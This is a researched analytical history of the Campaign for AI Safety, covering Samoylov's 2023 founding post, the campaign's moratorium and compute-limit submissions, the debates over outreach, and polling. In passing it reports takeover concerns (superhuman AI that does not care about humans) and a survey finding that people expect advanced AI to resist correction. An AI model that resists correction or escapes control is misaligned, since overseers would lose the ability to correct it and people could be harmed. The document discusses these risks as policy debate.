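# The founding of the Campaign for AI Safety in 2023 and Nik Samoylov's move into AI advocacy

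## How Nik Samoylov came to start the campaign

Nik Samoylov, the founder of the market research firm Conjointly, started the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, around the end of March 2023. Its purpose was to win public support for stopping the development of more capable AI. A few months later the business news site Startup Daily, in *Artificial intelligence has a massive image problem, even among younger Australians* (2023), called the campaign a lobby group and Samoylov the "Queensland founder" of Conjointly.

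The campaign was concerned with existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who fear such an outcome from AI mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They fear that companies will build AGI before anyone has solved alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. One proposed remedy is a moratorium, a legally enforced stop on developing more capable AI, for a fixed time or indefinitely.

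### March 2023

The idea of a moratorium reached a wide public in the second half of March 2023. On 14 March OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, its most capable model up to then. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. The company also said it had correctly predicted one measure of GPT-4's training error from models that used a ten-thousandth of the computation, but that some capabilities remained hard to predict. The announcement is undated, but Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted from it on his blog on 14 March, and the first version of the model was labelled gpt-4-0314.

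The pause letter came two weeks later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dates *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) to 22 March, but the letter made news only on 28 and 29 March. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, gave the number of signatures as more than 1,100 on the night of 28 March. Fortune (2023) gave the same figure the next day and listed among the signatories Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

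The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system built under the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

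This request was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the request far too small. He had worked on the alignment problem for about twenty years and belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to it. In an article TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that he respected the letter's signatories and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had declined to sign. He argued that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and that researchers might cross that line without noticing. Nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, he argued, and one that did not care would use the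 matter they are made of for something else. Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but he expected the first serious failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone. He thought that making such AI safe could easily take thirty years and that no laboratory had a credible plan for doing it.

From this he drew a programme of his own:

- an indefinite and worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries
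- the closure of the large computer clusters on which companies train their most powerful models
- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use for training, which would come down over the years as training methods became more efficient
- a register of all sales of the specialised chips, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement was building one

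The last point drew so much criticism that he added a clarification on 31 March. He wrote that he had meant the allied countries should hold to the policy even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate, and that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky's argument came up at a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after it appeared. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way across the government. Doocy then cited an expert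 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy said that it "sounds crazy" and asked, "But is it?" She referred again to the process and, after more laughter, thanked him for the drama and took the next question.

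Doocy did not name the expert, but Fox News identified him as Yudkowsky in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Doocy's summary also left out a condition. Yudkowsky had written that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances was that everyone would die, which is not quite a prediction about what happens if nobody declares a pause.

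A transcript doesn't clearly show how much of the laughter was at the idea and how much at the reporter, and Jean-Pierre's own remarks were about the reporter's manner. People who took the risk seriously heard it as ridicule of the idea. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), a report for The Independent, put the laugh in the headline. A few months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* said that the press secretary had "laughed at the notion of extinction risks from AI", and contrasted this with the administration's newer research plan, which called for work on existential risk from AGI.

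### Samoylov's work before the campaign

As far as his published work shows, Samoylov took no part in these debates before 2023. His career was in consulting and market research. He spent three years as a tutor and research assistant at the Australian National University, then three and a half at the management consultancy Bain & Company, according to Daily Research News Online's trade news item *Aus Start-Up Automates Conjoint and Discrete Choice* (2017). In August 2016 he and Ujwal Kayande, a professor at Melbourne Business School, began to build the company that became Conjointly. They told Startup Daily that they funded it themselves and hired two developers abroad, but wrote the analytical core on their own (*Online platform Conjoint.ly is looking to automate conjoint analysis in market research*, 2017).

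The company takes its name from conjoint analysis, a survey method for finding out what makes people choose one product over another. Respondents repeatedly choose which of several versions of a product they would buy, with features and prices that vary each time. A statistical model then estimates from these choices how much each feature mattered and how much people would pay for it. Specialists with dedicated software used to take a couple of months to do this work. Samoylov and Kayande offered to automate it and deliver results in days, at prices starting at $1,000. Conjointly now describes itself as a general survey platform with headquarters in Australia, staff on five continents and more than 10,000 completed projects.

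Samoylov spoke favourably about AI in those years. He told Startup Daily in 2017 that the founders had realised AI would automate more and more management methods, including market research, and "just wanted to contribute to this trend". But he did not expect AI to automate everything. In *Nik Samoylov*, an undated Data Gurus Podcast episode about automation in the industry, he predicted that core skills such as drafting questionnaires would stay in demand. He was talking about software that takes over particular tasks, and expecting such software does not require believing in AGI.

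### The founding post

He announced the campaign in a post titled "Campaign for AI Safety: Please join me" on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where people had argued about AI risk for more than a decade. The post refers to the laughter at a "recent White House press conference", so he cannot have finished it before the briefing of 30 March, which began at 2:32 pm in Washington, early morning on 31 March in Queensland. The post's page lists a comment elsewhere on the forum that linked to it at 20:13 UTC on 1 April, so he published it within about two days of the briefing.

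Samoylov opened *Campaign for AI Safety* by saying that he generally agreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote that AI developers had to slow down radically and that society had to put "unfathomable amounts of resources" into alignment research. Laws and treaties would have to keep the situation under control for as long as possible, in the hope that researchers would solve the problem in time. He neither endorsed nor distanced himself from the more drastic parts of Yudkowsky's programme, such as the airstrikes.

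He took the laughter at the White House as a sign of how far public debate was from sensible caution, but he thought this could change. He pointed out that few people laugh at nuclear weapons now, and that people can cooperate and take a danger seriously. In his view, the public lacked an understanding of what misaligned AI could do. "Democracy does not work in darkness," he wrote, arguing that people had to know the dangers, the uncertainties and how they could contribute. So he proposed a campaign to raise public awareness of existential risk from AI.

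For a market researcher, Samoylov offered little evidence for this diagnosis. He cited no survey, and his only sign of public opinion was the mood of reporters and officials at one briefing, where the questioner was playing for effect. He also assumed, without arguing the point, that better-informed voters would demand a slowdown. Yudkowsky had offered slight, secondhand support for that assumption in TIME. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the extinction risk, tended to conclude that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

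In his appeal for help, Samoylov asked above all for people who worked in advertising, marketing, public relations, activism, politics or law. He also wanted anyone who could make a website, produce publicity material, meet journalists, keep accounts or raise funds. He did not list AI researchers, and he asked readers to pass the message on to people who did not read LessWrong but were frightened and wanted to do something. The campaign already had a web address and consisted of two people.

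Samoylov said he did not know exactly how the campaign would run or which countries it should focus on, and he expected to contribute only a very small part of the total effort. For the time being, he thought he could be most useful coordinating other people and keeping operations going.

Several readers urged him to consult people in the field before he did anything in public. Samoylov replied that he was new to the subject. He wrote that he had dismissed AGI as nonsense, because the AI products he saw looked like gimmicks and general abilities were improving only slowly, until he had "a rude shock a couple of weeks ago".

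GPT-4 is at most a good guess at why he changed his mind. If he wrote the comment within days of the post, a couple of weeks earlier means the middle of March, close to GPT-4's release on the 14th. The same timing makes the pause letter and the TIME article unlikely causes, since both had been in the news for only a few days. But he named neither GPT-4 nor the letter in the post or the comment, and he did not describe what had shocked him. The only prompts he mentioned were Yudkowsky's argument and the laughter that met it, so the month's other events can only be treated as background.

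He promised readers that he would take their advice and consult others, but he now took a stronger position than he had in the post, where he had written of slowing down. He wrote that alignment was not going to be solved any time soon and that the best course was to shut down progress on new capabilities indefinitely. He did not see that happening "without the force of law", and he accepted that this would mean politics.

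## What the campaign asked governments to do

Between July and October 2023, the campaign turned Samoylov's call for "the force of law" into proposals to two state parliaments and the federal government. During this period it also changed how it described its aim.

### The stated aim

In the comments under his founding post, Samoylov had called for an indefinite shutdown of progress on new capabilities. The Campaign for AI Safety made a similar demand on 2 July in *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission on copyright to a committee of the New South Wales (NSW) parliament. It described itself as an association that wanted "a stop on the advancement of AI capabilities" and stronger regulation. The submission set no time limit on the stop and exempted no kind of AI.

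By late August, the description of the campaign's aims was milder and no longer included the word "stop". Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023), a polling company's press release, said the campaign aimed to increase public understanding of the dangers and to encourage regulation against autonomous weapons, biological threats, human extinction and AI that was "uncontrollable and overly capable". In October, the campaign again called for a stop, but only on "certain AI capabilities", in its *Submission* (2023), its main submission to the NSW committee. It also asked for rules that would promote and mandate ethical AI.

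The campaign's central demand stayed the same and most of the change was in presentation, although these descriptions suggest a retreat from a stop to ordinary regulation. In the August press release, Samoylov said that the government had no time to delay "banning the development of dangerous AI". In October the campaign still wanted to prevent the development of any AI more powerful and intelligent than what already existed. The word "certain" did narrow the demand on paper, to general-purpose systems and systems with dangerous capabilities. But Samoylov's worry in the spring had been AGI, so he had probably never wanted to stop work on AI such as software that finds cracks in bridges.

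The campaign's reasons changed more than its demand did. In his founding post, Samoylov had written about misaligned AI and existential risk. In October the campaign argued mostly from misuse and malfunction, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and engineered viruses, and added a long chapter on jobs, wages and the market power of large technology companies. The campaign did not explain this choice, but it may have chosen these issues because a state committee can do more about them than about extinction.

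### Copyright and the federal consultation

The July submission contained nine recommendations. The most important was that anyone training a model on copyrighted work should need the owner's specific consent, given in a separate agreement and not through a website's terms of service. Owners should be able to refuse particular uses, such as imitation of their style, and to bargain collectively for payment. Developers would have to publish full references to their training data. Training on the output of a model trained on copyrighted work would count as training on that work. "Fair use" would be no defence, and both the trainers and the users of a model would be liable for infringement. Nobody could claim copyright in material that AI had generated substantially or completely.

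The campaign gave three reasons why copyright mattered for AI safety. The first was scientific. Researchers disagree about whether large models develop new abilities unpredictably as they grow or largely repeat what was in their training data, and they cannot settle the question without knowing what the data were. The second was that enforcement would reduce the concentration of power in AI companies. This is doubtful, because a company as rich as Google can pay for licences that a small competitor cannot afford. Third, the campaign openly wanted to use copyright to slow AI development, whatever artists might gain from it. Companies would need time to regroup, and this could "cool down competitive race dynamics".

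The campaign conceded that copyright was a federal matter and asked the NSW parliament to press for national legislation. The federal government has since moved partly in this direction. *Keep Australians safe*, a Department of Industry, Science and Resources page on its AI policy, reports that the government has ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy protected works for analysis without permission. The government is still consulting on other changes, and the department does not connect the decision with the campaign.

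In August the campaign responded to an Australian federal consultation on safe and responsible AI. According to its own summary two months later, it asked the government to close gaps in existing law on consumer protection, copyright and public administration, and to create new laws and bodies for risks specific to AI. It proposed one risk-based framework for developing AI and another for using it. It also wanted the government to ban the development and use of highly advanced AI that was uninterpretable, was "agentic" (meaning it acted without a human in the loop), and showed signs of dangerous capabilities.

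The scope of the ban depends on how the "and" in that list is read. If a system had to meet all three conditions to be banned, a company could go on building more powerful chatbots as long as the chatbots did not act on their own. If any one condition was enough, the ban would cover nearly all modern AI, since the campaign counted everything based on deep learning as uninterpretable. The campaign's other proposals suggest that it meant something closer to the second reading, but the wording left this unclear.

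The Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* in January 2024, and it contained much less than the campaign had asked for. The government said it would consider mandatory guardrails. In the meantime, it would appoint an expert advisory body and work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labelling of AI-generated material.

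The Campaign for AI Safety also made a submission to the South Australian parliament's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It announced the submission in a newsletter but did not describe what it had asked for.

### The October submission

The October submission is the fullest account of what the campaign wanted. Because most of the relevant law is federal, the campaign presented its proposals as ways for NSW to address the risks that federal law would not.

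On liability, the campaign wanted anyone harmed by an AI system to be able to sue every company in the supply chain. For example, a job applicant rejected because of biased recruitment software could sue the business that used it, the software's supplier and the laboratory that trained the underlying model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The campaign argued that victims struggled to get redress because supply chains were complex and models opaque, and that the threat of lawsuits would make developers put safety first. It took the details of its proposal from the law firm Shine Lawyers. The law would presume that developers owed a duty to users and third parties, though a developer could rebut that presumption. The duty would cover only significant harm, including purely mental or purely economic harm. Contract terms that excluded liability or barred class actions would be void.

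Legal liability would help against biased software and faulty products. It would do much less about existential risk, because nobody can claim damages if nobody survives, and a company can't pay more than it owns. That is a good reason for the campaign to have wanted bans too.

The first ban the campaign asked for was on opaque, general-purpose or agentic AI in critical infrastructure and government services. The campaign feared that a single malfunction or "jailbreak" (a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules) could make people lose control of dams, electricity or air traffic. Developers cannot explain how such models reach their decisions, so operators cannot check in advance that the models will work safely.

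The campaign's examples did not fit its proposed ban on opaque models well. It cited Robodebt, the federal scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, as a misuse of AI. But Robodebt worked by averaging people's annual incomes, a simple method that was easy to explain, so the ban would not have covered it. The campaign also praised computer vision that detects cracks in bridges and tunnels, although much of that software uses deep learning, which the campaign wanted to keep out of infrastructure.

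The campaign wanted New South Wales to redirect money from AI adoption and capability research to safety research. It argued that businesses were already adopting AI enthusiastically without help, while developers racing each other had little private incentive to invest in safety. It also argued that the state might gain a competitive advantage in a young field. Some of the money would come from existing grants for computer science and fundamental science, but the campaign did not discuss what those fields would lose.

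Finally, the campaign wanted NSW to prohibit the development of general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4. It argued that such systems are hard to control once they exist because people can copy them. The state would monitor the electricity use of data centres, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report large computations, and offenders would face criminal penalties or fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover.

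### The limit of 10^23 FLOP

The campaign proposed a much lower limit for the government's own use of AI, under which agencies could not use any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the number of operations used in training (the training compute) is a rough measure of a model's power. The submission gives the limit as "1023 FLOP" because the exponent lost its formatting. The campaign described it as approximately the training compute of the original GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

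The usual estimate multiplies the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable values it learns) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. The six comes from counting about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so

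6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is three times the limit, so the limit would have excluded the model it was meant to match. The campaign's figure was fair as an order of magnitude, but a legal limit has to be an exact number. The largest model allowed, trained on the same amount of data, would have had about 56 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3.

The campaign also claimed that the limit would not disrupt business, because the "vast majority of technologies" fell below it, including OpenAI's most-used services for software developers. The claim about most technologies is true if one counts spam filters, recommendation systems and similar software. It is mostly wrong for large language models, as readers can check against the numbers that developers published for models such as Llama 2, a family that Meta released in July 2023, and PaLM, the predecessor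 of the model behind Google's chatbot Bard.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, smallest | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.84 × 10^23 | 0.8 times |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3 times |
| Llama 2, largest | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8 times |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 × 10^23 | 25 times |

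OpenAI never published these figures for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, its main models at the time, so outsiders can't check the claim about its services exactly. GPT-4 was certainly far over the limit, and GPT-3.5 was too if it was about as large as GPT-3. The campaign also called ChatGPT and Bard helpful and recommended guidelines for public servants who use them, although its own limit would probably have stopped the government from using either.

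One problem is that the campaign named two benchmarks. It proposed that the government use nothing more capable than "GPT-3 or GPT-4", then picked GPT-3 as the starting point because those models had been around since 2020. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 200 times the proposed limit, so the two benchmarks would lead to very different rules. The proposed ban on development used GPT-4 as its benchmark. A company in NSW could then have legally built a model that the state's own agencies could not use. That is defensible if one wants the government to be more cautious than the market, but the campaign did not make that argument.

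It acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure, because better algorithms and data might produce more powerful models with less computation. It therefore also wanted a minister to have the power to ban particular technologies. Newer models were already achieving more with less computation. The smallest Llama 2 model, which was under the limit, scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

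The European Union now uses the campaign's figure of 10^23 FLOP for a much lighter purpose. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, training compute above that level is one sign that a model capable of generating text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose AI. Developers of general-purpose AI must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The Act doesn't ban models for exceeding either threshold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* also proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as the point beyond which nobody knew how capable or safe a model would be, and recommended raising it as models above it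 proved safe. The campaign's limit was a hundred times lower and covered models that people had been using for three years.

### Stopping early and stopping alone

The case for an early legal stop holds without these numbers, because stopping too late is harder to reverse than stopping too early. An early ban makes people wait longer for the benefits of better AI, but governments can lift it later. If governments act too late, someone may already have built and copied a system that nobody can control. Developers may get no clear warning before that happens, because they cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. A company also cannot easily stop by itself while its competitors carry on. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a policy paper from the same month as the October submission, called voluntary commitments by AI companies an inappropriate and insufficient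 response to extinction risk.

Someone could accept the campaign's other claims and still reject the ban if they thought disaster very unlikely or the benefits lost by waiting very large. The campaign addressed the lost benefits by asserting that AI was already at an "optimal level", with manageable risks and many years of benefits still to come. It did not estimate what people would forgo, for instance in medicine.

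A ban in NSW also could not stop developers in California. The campaign admitted that nearly all advanced development took place outside Australia and that its ban would have minimal impact in the state, but it wanted the ban anyway as a response to AI scientists' public warnings. Because NSW had little advanced development to ban, the proposal would have caused little disruption and done little to slow AI development. Its value would have been mainly as an example to other governments.

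The campaign's better answer relied on the state's power over what companies sell in NSW. Google, Meta and Microsoft all had offices and customers there, so the state could require them to disclose training data and safety tests before supplying high-risk systems. If Britain, the United States or the EU began to license developers, NSW could admit high-risk systems only from licensed developers, without building its own regulator. But that depended on other governments acting first, and Congress never enacted one of the campaign's models, a licensing framework from the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Refusing to buy a dangerous system also would not protect the state if the system could do harm from abroad.

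Only an international agreement would address that problem. The Campaign for AI Safety held a student competition to draft a moratorium treaty and was preparing a submission to a United Nations review of AI governance. Others developed the idea further. Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap on computing power and a multinational consortium under democratic oversight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a path to a global moratorium that begins with countries jointly developing the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available, much as the campaign had wanted. Public support has also grown, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter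 65* reported that 50,000 people had signed a letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No government has yet agreed to such a treaty.

In its July 2024 report, the NSW committee recommended that the state appoint a chief AI officer and look for gaps in existing law, and that parliament set up a standing committee on AI. The search for gaps could lead to changes to liability, but the committee did not take up the campaign's central demand, and recommended neither a ban on developing more powerful models nor a limit on training compute.

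## Whether a newcomer should campaign to the public

The readers who urged Samoylov to be cautious in 2023 doubted that someone who had believed in the danger of AI for only a couple of weeks should advertise it to the public. They did not dispute that AI was dangerous.

### The case for caution

In the comments under *Campaign for AI Safety*, one reader warned Samoylov about the unilateralist's curse. When many parties can each take a harmful step alone, someone tends to take it, because the most optimistic one acts. Suppose ten groups consider a publicity campaign that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it helpful. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The remedy is to compare judgements before acting, so the reader told him to find the people already working on the problem and coordinate with them.

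Another commenter cited OpenAI as a warning, writing that Elon Musk had been determined to act before talking to anyone and that the resulting company seemed to have "sealed humanity's fate". A different reader pointed out that months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman had held a dinner in California to discuss starting a research organisation, and the guests included Musk and the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. Someone replied that nobody from Yudkowsky's institute, or with a similar outlook, had been there. The example is weaker than it first looked, because OpenAI's founders did consult people, but consulting prevents little if it leaves out those likely to object.

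One reader thought a public relations campaign could work but wanted Samoylov to first take a course in AI governance and think through how publicity would lead to a good result. For example, if the government paid for alignment research, scientists might just relabel their existing work. The reader also disliked the slogan that small groups of AI researchers must not take the critical decisions. The reader agreed that researchers should consult others, but thought politicians would probably be clueless and care more about appearance than substance.

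A commenter also objected to advertising itself, fearing that a conventional campaign would draw AI into ordinary political argument, where people judge facts badly. They saw no point in seeking attention without something definite to communicate. But they admitted that these were only first impressions and told Samoylov to try what he knew how to do.

Samoylov promised to consult others but still wanted a legal stop, and he could have used the unilateralist's curse to argue for one. If every AI company decides for itself whether a more powerful model is safe, the most optimistic company will build it. The obvious solution is a law that binds them all, and passing one means dealing with politicians, even poorly informed ones. The curse also matters most when a single actor can do great harm, which is more plausible for an AI laboratory than for an unknown association. The cautious readers'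 best answer is that a bad campaign could discredit better ones that come later.

### Whether there was time to wait

The argument resumed when a supporter reposted one of Samoylov's newsletters on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The supporter, not Samoylov, added that the question of whether anyone should do mass outreach (addressing the general public through advertising, media and protest) was "over" because several groups were already doing it.

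A LessWrong reader rightly called it a fallacy, since people who have started something can stop, and others still have to decide whether to give money or start something similar. A critic on the other forum found the statement hostile and saw a decent chance that inexperienced campaigners would damage future efforts. But this critic had spoken to Samoylov, thought some of his work was great and was especially excited about his tests of different messages.

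A defender of the campaign replied that "analysis paralysis" could be lethal. Companies were already building data centres with Nvidia's new H100 chips, and the defender thought humanity needed to arrange a pause within a few months to have a 90% chance of survival.

The two sides therefore disagreed about how much time there was, whether clumsy outreach does lasting harm, and whether public concern can become policy. The defender was too pessimistic about time. Governments did not agree on a pause in those months or in the three years that followed, and campaigners can still ask for one. The defender's estimate concerned the odds of survival, so people's survival so far does not refute it. But Samoylov could have spent several weeks taking advice without missing the last opportunity. A much longer wait would have been risky, because the pause letter had put the subject in the news and nobody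 knew how long the interest would last.

### How public pressure could backfire

In September 2023, during an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI, an opponent of public campaigning argued in more detail that it does harm. The opponent guessed that a public message has room for about five words, so people would demand a simple pause and have no patience for the policy the opponent preferred, a conditional pause that starts only when tests show that a model may be dangerous.

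Companies under such pressure would choose safety work for how it looked. In the worst case they would replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Alignment research would suffer badly because the best of it is technical and hard to explain. Governments would choose policies the same way, much as some have banned plastic straws. The critic imagined a public that had turned against training models on human ratings of their answers, a standard method. Heavy regulation of that method might push companies towards letting AI systems improve themselves, which the critic thought much more dangerous. Once AI risk was controversial, politicians who might have acted quietly could deadlock.

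The critic saw one large advantage in public campaigning, which is that companies and governments get more done under pressure. Moderate negotiators can also use a blunt public demand as leverage for a subtler policy, but the critic doubted that this would work when even experts struggled to say what the right policy was.

This argument rests mostly on analogy, and its strength depends on what one expects from alignment research. Someone who thinks the companies' researchers are likely to succeed has a lot to lose if publicity distorts their work, but Samoylov had less to lose because he expected no solution soon. The risk of deadlock was a bigger problem for him, because his whole plan relied on legislation.

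### What the phrase tests found

Samoylov guarded against clumsy messages with message testing, which means surveying people's reactions to alternative wordings before using one in a campaign. He wanted to turn the results into a handbook on how to explain existential risk and argue for a moratorium.

In an early test, people, especially older people, did not respond well to "God-like AI". The Campaign for AI Safety then tested similar phrases for how agreeable and how concerning people found them, and reported that none did better on both measures. "Uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" caused more concern but were less agreeable. "Superintelligent AI species" was more agreeable but less concerning, as was a comparison of the gap between AI and people to the gap between adults and two-year-olds. The campaign settled on "godlike AI", without the hyphen or the capital letter, as a decent working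 term, particularly for younger audiences.

The campaign's newsletter announced these results without sample sizes or scores, so readers could not tell real differences from chance. This matters most for the claim that one spelling outperformed the other. A pollster needs about 4,000 people per version to reliably detect a gap of three percentage points between two versions.

Another problem is that the winning phrase, "Godlike AI", conveys power but leaves out the loss of control. Critics of outreach have pointed out that it is easier to convince people that AI will be powerful than that it will be dangerous, and that someone convinced only of its power may want their own country to build it first. "Uncontrollable AI" is closer to what Samoylov feared, and the campaign later concluded from another survey that it should explain uncontrollability, create urgency and encourage optimism about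 international cooperation.

The more frightening phrases may have put people off by scaring them, though the test could not show that. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists three reasons warnings of extinction are hard to communicate: people avoid reminders of their own death, misunderstand exponential growth and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives.

### The Roy Morgan polls

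The campaign's best-known evidence about public opinion came from a text-message poll that Roy Morgan conducted with it on 9–11 August 2023. Of the 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over who were polled, 57% thought AI creates more problems than it solves, and 20% thought it presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades.

Roy Morgan asked half the sample whether they agreed that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half whether they agreed that it "solves more problems than it creates". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and this tendency would push the results of the two halves in opposite directions. But when the company combined the answers, it counted people who disagreed that AI solves more problems than it creates as saying that it creates more, even if they thought the two were about equal. It also did not publish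 separate results for the two halves, which would have shown how much the wording mattered.

The extinction question allowed only yes or no. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably answer yes because 1% is a risk, while someone who put it at 5% might answer no because extinction was unlikely. The 20% therefore does not measure how probable Australians thought extinction was, or how many expected it.

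Survey answers about extinction are very sensitive to framing, according to AI Impacts, a research group that has reviewed polls on AI. In one American poll from 2023 on its list, 55% were worried about AI as an existential threat. That is nearly three times the Australian figure, but the American question was about worry, while the Australian one set a deadline of twenty years. To avoid suggesting an answer, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers.

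Two years later the Australian figures were higher. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) gives the results of a survey of 3,543 adults on 2–4 October 2025:

| | August 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,481, aged 16 and over | 3,543, aged 18 and over |
| AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% | 65% |
| AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades | 20% | 25% |

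The rise is probably real. The margin of error from sampling is about 2.5 points for the five-point increase and about three points for the eight-point increase, though weighting makes both somewhat wider. The different age limits matter little, because people aged 16 and 17 make up only about 3% of Australians over 15. Even if all of them had answered no in 2023, leaving them out would have raised the 20% by less than a point. The results for small states are much less reliable. Tasmania had the highest share expecting a risk of extinction in 2023, at 37%, and the lowest in 2025, at 15%.

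People's reasons for distrusting AI had little to do with extinction, the campaign's main fear. In 2023 they most often mentioned job losses, the need for regulation and misuse. In 2025 the leading reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccuracy (19%), environmental harm (18%), misinformation (17%) and job losses (14%). Even in 2023, only 28% of those who thought AI creates more problems than it solves saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10% of everyone else.

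The campaign also ran a tracking survey in the United States. Its newsletter reported that the perception of existential risk had held steady in the second wave, on 27–28 August 2023, while more people seemed to agree that advanced AI would resist correction and that AGI would arrive soon. The newsletter's text gives no percentages or sample size for these changes.

These tests and polls cannot show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. The phrase tests measured immediate reactions, and nobody checked whether they lasted. The 2023 Australian poll measured opinion only once, and by the time of the 2025 poll millions of people had used chatbots and read two more years of news about them, which could also have changed their views. The pollsters did not compare people who had seen the campaign's advertisements with people who had not. Samoylov could have tested for an effect by surveying people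 in Cairns, where he was running a radio advertisement, and in a similar city without one, before and after the broadcasts.

### The 2026 argument over a mass movement

By 2026 the argument was about a much larger effort. PauseAI, an international network of volunteer groups that wants a treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, was appealing for money to build a mass movement. Its leaders argued that even legislators who believe the warnings lack a reason to act, because taking on the AI industry uses up political capital and few voters have asked for it. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February, a member of the European Parliament had agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI's view was that experts can supply the arguments, and that letters and protests show politicians how many voters care.

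A PauseAI volunteer in Australia had a similar experience. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's office, a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys had found widespread concern. AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1% of people name AI as the most important political issue. This supports PauseAI's diagnosis and suggests that a poll like Roy Morgan's puts little pressure on a government by itself.

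It is less clear that PauseAI can supply the pressure. The group had spent under $600,000 since 2023 and was active in more than 15 countries, but about 300 people attended its London protest in February 2026, which it called the largest AI safety protest to date. *Effective AI Outreach* cites the campaigns against nuclear weapons as proof that public feeling can force institutions to respond. Those campaigns were far larger, and a list of famous successes leaves out the movements that failed. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller allows that PauseAI could succeed more modestly, as a special interest group rather than a mass movement.

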